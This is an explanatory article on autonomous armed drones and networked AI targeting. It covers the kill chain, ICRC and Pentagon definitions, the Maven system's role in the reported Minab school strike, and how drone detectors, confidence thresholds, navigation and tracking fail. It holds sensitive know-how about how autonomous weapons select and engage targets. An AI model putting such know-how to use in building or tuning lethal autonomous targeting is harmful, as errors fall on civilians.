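# Autonomous armed drones and robotic enforcers: how networked AI comes to apply lethal force, and how it goes wrong

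## What autonomous armed drones and robots are

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon, or that is itself the weapon and explodes when it reaches its target. Armed ground robots and armed uncrewed boats are the equivalents on land and at sea. A human operator steers most of these machines by radio and decides what to attack. In some, software does part of that work, and in a few it also picks the object or person to attack. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects a target and applies force to it without further human intervention. A robotic enforcer is a robot that guards, polices or controls people and is armed or otherwise able to use force, whether a person or software steers it.

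### The chain behind an attack

In an attack with any weapon, someone finds a possible target, identifies it, decides whether to attack it, strikes, and assesses the result. Armed forces call these five steps the kill chain. Ukraine's defence ministry presents AI as a way to improve it, according to Outlook India (2026).

The steps can be split among several machines and people. A reconnaissance drone may find a vehicle, an analyst or a program at a headquarters may identify it, a commander may decide whether to attack, and a second drone may carry out the strike. Software can take over any of these steps and leave the rest to people, so we learn little from hearing that a drone "has AI" unless we also know which step the AI performs. Errors carry over into later steps. If an analyst or a program mistakes a minibus for a troop carrier, better guidance during the strike only makes it more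 likely to hit the minibus.

### One drone, three arrangements

A pilot flies a small first-person-view drone by watching the video from its camera. In the basic remotely piloted version, the pilot sees the target, recognises it and steers the drone until impact. Software may steady the flight or help with navigation. If jamming, terrain or distance breaks the radio link on the way, the attack usually fails.

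With last-mile autonomy, the pilot still finds the target and marks it on screen. Software then follows the marked object through the camera and steers the drone for the final seconds, even if the link to the pilot fails. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes tests in September 2026 in which each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, sells this function as an add-on module with its own camera that fits other makers' drones. Prices start at $150, and the firm claims the module raises hit rates two to five times.

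The same drone works as an autonomous weapon when its software, rather than its operators, selects the target. The operators load software trained to recognise some category of object, send the drone to an area, and leave the software to attack whatever matches. Ukrainian investigators concluded that a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 worked this way.

The last two arrangements can use the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in the software and the human decision, which an observer on the ground can't see. In Zaporizhzhia the investigators could tell which arrangement the drone used because the small computer they pulled from the wreckage was not encrypted. The YFQ-44A, a larger uncrewed jet that the US Air Force is buying to fly alongside crewed fighters, has even switched from one company's autonomy software to another's in mid-flight.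 The last step of the chain also changes when a drone has no transmitter, because it can't send back video and the unit that launched it has to find out some other way what it hit.

### Two definitions and their edges

Much of the debate relies on a definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. The ICRC earlier described autonomous weapons as systems that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". ICRC (2026) describes them as weapons that "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". Read literally, the word "can" extends the definition to weapons with this ability even when their users leave the autonomous mode switched off.

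The ICRC's account of how these weapons work is more useful than either formula. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors detect features such as heat, shape, movement or speed, and its software compares them with a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing to attack. If they match, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it therefore does not know in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

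American policy uses nearly the same words. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. So a drone is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it after a tank column that a scout has just reported, and autonomous if the operator sends it to attack any tank of a given model. A drone with last-mile autonomy counts as semi-autonomous, because the operator has picked the target.

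The category of some weapons depends on how they are used. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in front of the seeker when it turns on. The same missile would be hard to classify as semi-autonomous if it were fired blindly into a busy area.

In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) gives a harder case. A brigade launches drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. May the drones now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation? A human chose the group, but it no longer exists as the human saw it, and the directive doesn't specify how narrowly an operator must define a target group.

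Neither definition mentions AI. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the common wording covers ordinary systems that armed forces have used for decades. Landmines arguably fit it too, though the Pentagon's directive explicitly excludes them.

Much military AI, however, falls outside both. Software that only navigates or analyses intelligence does not make a weapon autonomous. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* adds that the American definition excludes even a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area before it attacks, if a person chose its target beforehand.

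The most disputed omission is software that proposes targets for a person to approve. The Pentagon counts a weapon that contains such software as semi-autonomous, but its directive does not apply to software that runs at a headquarters and is not part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the definition should cover this software as well as the munition. It says that software which merges sensor feeds and assigns targets already selects and engages in the directive's own sense, and will soon do so with no operator involved. The proposed definition is very broad. It would cover any military program whose actions can lead to a kill, and would put planning tools under rules that the Pentagon wrote for weapons. But the paper is right that the choice is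 made in the software, and a wrong identification there can lead to a death even in an attack that involves no autonomous weapon.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but no new version appears to have come out, so the 2023 wording remains the one to use. In early September, states agreed on an international text describing what such weapons are, but they have not yet published it.

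### Human in, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and officials often describe human control as a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody has a part in the attack after launch. The Pentagon's "operator-supervised" weapons are the on-the-loop kind, and it counts them as autonomous because they attack by themselves unless the operator overrides them.

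These labels are not agreed legal classes, as Outlook India notes, and one weapon can fit several of them. Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, which shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. C-RAM fits more than one of the American definitions, depending on the mode its crew selects.

The bigger problem is that the labels show whether a person is involved but not what that person does. An officer who watches a house for an hour before approving a strike is in the loop, and so is one who approves a list of machine-proposed targets in a few seconds each, seeing only what the software supplies. A supervisor on the loop may have a minute to step in, or less time than it takes to read the screen. Even when people are out of the loop, they have already chosen the area, the launch time and the category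 of object to attack. The software has far more opportunity to kill civilians by mistake when a drone is sent towards a petrol station in a city than when it is sent to attack warships in an empty stretch of sea.

American policy avoids the labels and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that also has no formal definition. Tan cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations said the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on where and how the weapon operates. This is reasonable, but it also means that two people can both endorse "appropriate human judgment" and have entirely different weapons in mind.

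The law of war relies on human judgement. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Applying either rule requires knowledge of a particular place at a particular time, and according to the ICRC, the user of an autonomous weapon lacks some of that knowledge. Policing has its own, stricter test for the use of force.

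### Why armed forces want autonomy

One reason to make armed drones autonomous is radio jamming. Both armies in Ukraine jam signals so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target. A former Pentagon official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09 argued in War on the Rocks that this disruption had made AI-enabled weapons a necessity. Jamming the control link doesn't stop a drone that can fly without one. Flying without a link also keeps the operator safer, because radio transmissions give away the operator's position.

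People are also in short supply. Bondar and Mande count three to six people for a single first-person-view drone hitting one target: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer preparing the explosive, and a commander who makes the decision. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. It is hard to see how any army could keep expanding its drone use by training more pilots.

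Speed matters most in defence. In October 2025 alone, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones, which are cheap long-range attack aircraft, at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine's defence ministry says that in its newer interceptor drones, the operator selects the incoming aircraft and gives the command, and the system can then guide itself and engage. Cost also favours autonomy. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, part of a shift from costly weapons to cheap autonomous ones.

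These reasons do not all support the same degree of autonomy. Jamming can be countered in other ways. Russia adopted drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed, and then mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. If jamming cuts the link only near the target, last-mile autonomy can finish the flight and still leave the choice of target to the pilot. It does not help if the link fails before the pilot has seen the target, and it does little to reduce the number of people needed, since someone still has to fly each drone most of the way. The pressure to let software choose the target comes from these two limits, and better last-mile guidance will not remove it.

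### Older autonomous weapons

Navies have long used autonomous weapons for one narrow job, defending ships against missiles. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy began fitting to its ships in 1980, has an automatic mode in which its radar and computer detect, track and fire on an incoming missile without a command from the crew. The crew may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to approve each shot. Air and missile defences on land have similar modes. The Pentagon exempts supervised defences of this kind from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons, provided they fire at objects and not at people.

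Loitering munitions extended autonomous targeting from defence to attack. Israel's Harpy, from around 1990, circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters whose signals match its stored library. Its crew need not know beforehand which transmitter it will hit. Harpy and ship-defence systems both follow fairly simple fixed rules about a distinctive signal, and few civilian objects resemble a missile closing on a ship. Drones that recognise objects with a camera and trained software can attack a far wider range of targets, in places where civilians live and drive, so decades of routine use of the older weapons are only limited evidence that the newer ones are safe.

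### How common each level was in late 2026

Armed drones are still mostly piloted remotely. Bondar and Mande estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. They describe dependence on a continuous link to an operator as the shared weakness of today's aerial drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats.

Last-mile autonomy has become routine for both armies. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The Hindustan Times report gives no starting figure, so these could still be a small share of all strikes. The ministry also said that a human decides whether to use the technology.

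Few reports describe software choosing a target by itself. A United Nations panel wrote in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not show that one had picked out and killed a person unaided. There is stronger evidence for the Zaporizhzhia strike, which Bondar called the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. That assessment is based on Ukrainian officials, specialists and forensic work, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

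Her paper with Mande states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, with Russia's V2U drone the closest, but some pages later it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two claims are consistent only if "end-to-end" means more than target selection. It does in the paper, where the machine must take a goal, plan its own route without satellite navigation, find the target and work out how to strike it. A drone can fall well short of that and still be an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

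The public record is thinner elsewhere. Tan interprets American policy to mean that the United States does not currently authorise the deployment of any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly said so. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed what it said was one soldier controlling a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another, of more than 200 aircraft. Nobody has independently verified the claim, and the autonomy it described was in planning flight paths under jamming, not in choosing targets. Software may well have selected its own target in more cases than are known, because proof tends to depend on somebody recovering a readable computer from the wreckage.

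## How networked AI builds a list of targets

Before anyone attacks a planned target, someone has to put it on a list. The US military now does much of this work with the Maven Smart System, a software platform from the data-analysis company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts review drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims the number doubles every six months, which would mean about 80,000 a year later.

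Maven shows officers at headquarters possible targets and ways of hitting them, but it is not itself a weapon. The United States used Maven heavily in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

### From many sensors to one map

The data comes from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted communications and written documents. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources through Maven in 2024. This is too much data for people to review themselves. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Many sensors also had their own data formats, and analysts sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. Project Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, estimated that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time assembling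 the data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Maven first searches the pictures with computer-vision models, which are programs that recognise objects. On live video, the models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst can confirm or reject the label. Maven then combines these detections on one map with radar, signals and the positions of friendly forces. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, calls the result a "common operating picture" (cited in Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

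Combining data in this way is called data fusion, and the hard part is deciding which reports concern the same thing. A radar return, a radio signal and a drone image from roughly the same spot may come from one vehicle or from three. If the software or the analyst joins them wrongly, the map can show a civilian lorry carrying a military radio that was in the next street.

Fusion can also count one source several times. Suppose a building has a one in ten chance of being military, and a certain kind of report is four times as likely if the building is military as if it is not. One such report raises the chance to about 31 per cent, and three independent reports would raise it to about 88 per cent. If all three repeat the same original, the chance is still about 31 per cent, but the officer at the screen sees three sources that agree. Reports can easily repeat each other when two agencies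 copy the same old record, or when an analyst reads the record first and then labels a photograph to match.

Uncertainty tends to get lost at this stage as well. An analyst may believe that a building is probably a barracks, but the map shows the same symbol it would show if the analyst were sure. If a map held 100 such symbols, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, about ten would be wrong, and the map would not show which. Exact coordinates add to the false confidence, because a position can be correct to within a metre while the description of what stands there is years out of date. Software can attach a confidence score or a date to each symbol, but this helps only if people look at the information and have time to act on it.

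### The target database

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the target database, the official record of places that US forces may attack. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that each of the thousands of locations has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its information up to date. Planners also keep "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. Maven compares the database with newer material, including public sources, to propose targets before and during a conflict.

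The database is much older than the software that reads it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was ten or twenty years old.

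A correct record can become false when the place it describes changes. When DIA data is old, officers should check it against recent images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and studies satellite pictures for the military. Whether they do depends on how many old records there are and how much time they have. If the newer information is in a system that isn't linked to the database, even a diligent officer may not find it.

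### Ranking, weapons and approval

The system then ranks the targets. In the planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Post's sources. Klare adds that commanders can request lists of a particular type of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and that after a strike the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

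A mislabelled building is ranked as if its label were correct. Iran's navy was one of President Trump's main targets, so a building listed as a naval facility had a good chance of ranking high. But The New York Times (2026) reports that the DIA had previously concentrated on Iran's missiles and on other countries, and had not treated the navy as a top priority. The war may therefore have put some of the least carefully maintained records near the top of the list.

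The system then pairs the target with a weapon. It proposes aircraft or other forces that could carry out the strike and compares them by distance, fuel and time to the target. The user can order the strike from the same screen. Stanley said that officers used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems to do this. The transfers were slow, but each one gave somebody a reason to look at the target again. The pairing software works out how best to hit the place, on the assumption that the record describes it correctly.

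People still have to approve the attack. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the usual process. A commander asks for options, intelligence staff assemble possible targets, a specialist matches them with weapons, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the result into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. A former senior defence official told the Post that approval usually comes from a three-star commander, or from someone more senior for sensitive targets. Analysts can also check the intelligence behind a target, an optional step called target vetting. Without it, the people who approve the attack may see only what the earlier steps supplied.

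Maven makes targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using it matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS says that Maven allows faster decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the exercise result it cites measures output and doesn't show how many targets were correct. Even if the share of wrong targets stays the same, ten times as many strikes will hit ten times as many wrong targets. That share may also rise if the number of people checking targets doesn't grow with the list.

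### What the language model was reported to do

Maven also includes a large language model, a type of AI that reads and writes text. During the opening attack on Iran, this was Anthropic's Claude. Press accounts differ on what it did. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Post attributes the suggestions, coordinates and ranking to Maven, and says combining Maven with Claude sped up the campaign. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

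Defense One argues that Claude is an add-on that helps Maven's other models work together and makes them easier to use, and that it doesn't recommend targets itself. Maven could fuse data and assess damage before it had any language model. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents.

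The narrower accounts are more convincing because they explain which part of the system does what. The claim about 1,000 targets seems to credit Claude with the output of Maven as a whole. A narrow role can still matter, because if a language model leaves an analyst's doubts out of its summary of a report, anyone who reads only the summary won't know about them.

Claude was already due to be removed from Maven when the war began. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had ordered its agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

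### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. A satellite image from 2013 shows the building and the base still sharing a compound. The New York Times found that a fence went up between them between 2013 and 2016, and the Post dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to the months after. Bloomberg, which interviewed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, reported that the walls and entrances were in place by about 2017. Images from 2018 show bright paint, a football field and places for pupils to assemble.

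In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that had no connection to the target database. Others reviewed the building in later years, but nobody corrected its entry, so the database still listed it as an IRGC facility in 2026.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians near targets. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme begun in 2022 that called for mapping civilians' locations live before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. The Free Press Journal, in its account of Bloomberg's findings, reports that CENTCOM's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one.

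In late February the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise the target list. Planners had added hundreds of locations in the preceding weeks, though it is not clear whether the school was among them. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the school had not already been on a list. Maven processed the site under its old label and recommended it as a target for the first day.

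Several checks could have caught the error. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that senior officers ignored them for "expediency". No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, and the rules did not require one to. It is unclear whether CENTCOM asked for the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a campaign.

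The satellite image that targeting staff used was reportedly about seven years old and did not show the school. But the wall and the football field were visible in 2018, so an image from 2019 should have shown them. Either the image was older than reported, or the people who read it did not recognise a school.

The provincial governor said the missiles struck at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the war began. One father told the Post that he reached the school at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. Nobody has publicly reconciled the two times. Pentagon investigators counted two Tomahawk cruise missiles, while Just Security, a law and policy journal, counts three missiles. The journal says between 170 and 264 pupils were present.

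American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. This average doesn't show how long reviewers spent on each target, because many crews were firing at once and planners had prepared the targets beforehand. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers would normally look over targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. It is not publicly known how long anyone spent on the Minab site. The nearest evidence is from Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which reports that preparing target lists could take staff hours in earlier conflicts, and that Maven helped reduce much of this work to minutes before the attack on Iran.

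Reported death tolls range from just over 150 to 182. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Iranian officials cited in March said at least 175 people had died. The best-documented figure is 156, which Minab's prosecutor announced in early April as the final toll. According to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, the prosecutor counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Drop Site News, an American outlet that interviewed survivors, relatives and rescuers, also reports at least 156 dead.

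### Competing explanations

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people and the database. A base like the one in Minab would have been a deliberate target, which analysts choose well in advance from intelligence and satellite images. AI at present mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. According to the sources, analysts missed the changes in the images, and either missed the public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Officials who spoke to the New York Times in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

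In 1999, long before Maven, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three people.

Sources in Bloomberg's investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), place more of the blame on trust in AI. They describe a series of smaller failures, including old intelligence, haste, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Some CENTCOM personnel apparently expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence, but it seems the software was not making that check. Their reliance on it is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

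Palantir rejects the blame, saying that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Since the strike, it has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag contradictions. A person familiar with the functions said they had already found some anomalies. The additions suggest that such a check was technically possible and that Maven lacked it in February, though they don't make Palantir responsible for the strike.

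Despite the conflicting headlines, the accounts agree that the false information came from an old record, and Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided to attack the school. The database error explains how the school got onto the list, but the haste, the staff cuts and the misplaced trust in Maven better explain why it stayed there through several rounds of human review. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have caught the mistake, since even an internet search could turn up the school. A tool built to catch such errors might have done so, but the AI-enabled system that CENTCOM used let the site through.

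The overreliance claim is also weak because it comes from unnamed officials describing what their colleagues expected of the software. If CNN's sources are right, some senior officers had warnings about old data and went ahead anyway, so they can't have been relying on Maven to flag it. Both accounts could be true of different people. An age warning also shows only that a record is old, and if many records on the list carried one, officers may have stopped treating it as a reason to pause. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

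### What the Pentagon has published

The Pentagon has not published its findings on the school strike. Some of its personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and an internal review reached the same preliminary conclusion by early March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted findings in April. The same report says that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the fuller intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. Bloomberg's sources said in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months.

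In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report on the Iran school strike until after the elections of 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House and Senate defence bills both contain language meant to force its release. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian news site summarising an article in The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike had still not been named.

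A UN-backed fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The White House dismissed the finding.

### The same list, another weapon

People approved the strike on Minab and carried it out with cruise missiles, not autonomous drones. The missiles seem to have hit their planned targets, since the New York Times describes the damage as the result of a precision strike. A pilot remotely flying a drone to the same coordinates would have started with the same false description, but might have seen the playground on the way.

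Operators of an autonomous weapon pick an area rather than a building, but they use the same map and database. If the map shows a naval base where there is now a school, they may send drones to hunt for military vehicles in a street where parents park. The drone's camera offers one more chance to notice the mistake, if the onboard software can tell a parent's car from a military vehicle.

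## How a drone recognises and attacks an object by itself

Onboard software can tell a family car from a military vehicle only by their appearance. It compares the camera's picture with patterns learned from earlier pictures, and it has no information about who is driving or why. The software also has to locate the drone, track the object and steer the drone into it, and a failure in any of these tasks, including recognition, can kill someone.

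The equipment is small and cheap. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes a module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, that soldiers attach to an ordinary first-person-view drone. The module lets the drone navigate by itself, recognise objects and lock on to one. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian firm Twist Robotics, explains in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) that developers separately train the software for navigation, for detection and tracking, and for planning the flight path. A drone can therefore be good at one of these jobs and bad at another. Twist starts the training in a photorealistic simulator and then adjusts the software on real drones.

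### Finding the way

Drones often get their position from satellites, but both armies in Ukraine jam those signals. A drone can instead find its position by matching its camera's view to stored images of the terrain along its route. Between matches, it estimates its position from its speed and direction, and the error grows until the next match. Ukrainian military intelligence thinks Russia's V2U drone probably navigates this way, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*.

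Matching the ground to stored images works badly where the ground has few features, as over water or large fields, and where it has changed since the images were taken. Snow or a month of shelling can change it enough to cause position errors. These errors can endanger civilians because the search area is often the main limit on an autonomous weapon. If a commander confines a drone to a road outside a village and the software misjudges the drone's position by a kilometre, the drone may search the village instead. It can then attack a vehicle that the commander never meant to put at risk, even if its recognition software works as designed.

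### Detecting and scoring objects

A drone recognises objects with software called a detector. To train one, developers collect images in which people have drawn a box around each object of interest and labelled it. The detector predicts the boxes and labels for each image, and the training program adjusts the detector's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to what people marked. After many rounds, the detector can find such objects in new images.

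In flight, the detector analyses each video frame and produces a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "lorry", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A detector for a single class of object needs so little computing power that, as Hindustan Times points out, it can run on a consumer circuit board and still let a drone make the final decision.

A detector's confidence score is a number produced by its training, and a score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 per cent chance of being right only if someone has checked such scores against results in similar conditions. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, quoted by Katie Livingstone in Air Force Times, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Detectors can easily fail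 in this way with unfamiliar objects. One trained to recognise only tanks and lorries has no class for a combine harvester, so it can only ignore the harvester or label it a tank or a lorry.

### Choosing a confidence threshold

Developers or operators set a confidence threshold, and the system treats any detection above it as real. Three measures describe the results. Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it marks as targets. Precision is the share of marked objects that are real targets.

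Suppose a drone's camera passes over 100 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. The figures in this table are invented, but they show how the three measures usually change with the threshold.

| Confidence threshold | Military vehicles marked (of 100) | Civilian vehicles marked (of 1,000) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 100 | 95% | 10% | 49% |
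| 0.6 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 2% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 3 | 50% | 0.3% | 94% |

At a threshold of 0.3 the software finds nearly every military vehicle, but more than half of the vehicles it marks are civilian. At 0.9 it misses half of the military vehicles and still marks three civilian ones. No threshold removes both kinds of error, and only a better detector, a better camera or an easier scene can reduce both at once. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the camera passes over, so the same detector would be less precise on a road with a smaller share of military vehicles.

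The right threshold depends on what happens after a detection. A low threshold may be sensible at a headquarters, where an analyst checks every detection and can reject the wrong ones. When a drone attacks by itself, nobody can reject them, which is a reason to set the threshold higher. But a higher threshold also makes the drone more likely to find nothing. It must still come down somewhere, so its designers have to decide whether it lands, destroys itself or flies to a fixed point.

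Armies may also have a reason to set the threshold too low. A unit will probably notice if its drone flies for a week without attacking anything, but if the drone has no transmitter, the unit may never learn that the drone hit a farmer's van. Most complaints would then be about missed targets, and the easiest way to answer them would be to lower the threshold.

### Following the object and flying into it

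A drone must keep track of an object to hit it, because both may be moving. Tracking software links the box around the object in one frame to the most similar box nearby in the next. Some systems require several detections in a row before they accept a target. This removes brief errors, such as a flash of sunlight, but helps less with lasting ones, because a puddle that looks like a vehicle in one frame will probably look like one in the next twenty.

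Tracking can also fail after the software or a pilot has picked the right object. If a lorry drives behind trees or smoke, the tracker has to estimate where it will come out. If another lorry appears there first, the tracker may follow that one. This is a weakness of last-mile autonomy, because if jamming has already cut the link, the pilot can neither see the change nor stop the drone.

On the final approach, the software repeatedly corrects the drone's course to bring it onto the object. According to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Ukrainian drones that have locked on fly the last few hundred metres by themselves. Wind, a late turn or a building in the way can make the drone miss. A detector trained to find vehicles may well ignore a wall, a cable or a balcony, so the drone needs other software to avoid them. A drone that misses still carries its explosive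 into whatever is beside or behind the target.

### Where recognition breaks

Distance is the simplest problem. In a camera picture that is 1,280 pixels wide and covers a 60-degree view, a vehicle five metres long fills about 55 pixels across at 100 metres, 11 at 500 metres, and only five or six at one kilometre. Five or six pixels may show that something is there, but not whether it is an army lorry or a lorry carrying vegetables. The details that distinguish the two, such as markings or the shape of the load, are much smaller than the vehicle. A lens with a narrower view puts more pixels on the vehicle but covers less ground.

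CSIS found that the range of target recognition in Ukraine had increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in the best conditions, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). Range doesn't measure how often the software mistakes something else for a tank at that distance, though. For Zvook, a Ukrainian network that recognises drones by their sound, CSIS reports a false alarm rate of 1.6 per cent. A false alarm rate for attack drones would be a much better measure of the danger to civilians than their range.

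Bad weather, poor light and cheap cameras reduce the detail in an image, much as distance does. Drone units in Ukraine have complained about the cameras. Terrain causes other errors. Heorhii Volkov, who commands the drone unit of Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that trees confused the software and that it could mistake puddles reflecting metallic colours for vehicles. Other soldiers said AI targeting worked best on flat, open ground. A detector that mistakes a puddle for a vehicle is responding to colour and shine, so an error that only wastes a drone in an empty forest could do harm in a village, where many things are shiny.

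A detector may mark a burnt-out tank again and again because it still has the outline of a tank, and people may be sheltering behind it or pulling out the wounded. But Volkov said AI targeting was most useful once a target was already burning and clearly visible. In one operation near Kharkiv, his unit sent drones with AI targeting against a hidden vehicle, but switched the AI on only after the first hit.

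Camouflage mainly reduces the share of targets a drone detects. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone in March 2026 that automatic targeting caught less than half of the targets because they were all camouflaged. CSIS is more optimistic, and describes models designed to spot decoys and camouflage that fool human eyes. Both accounts can be true, because a model may not do well what it was designed to do. Matviyuk's estimate is closer to a measure of results, though it is one maker's rough figure for his own part of the front. He thinks autonomous targeting suits large offensives, in which the enemy has not had time to hide.

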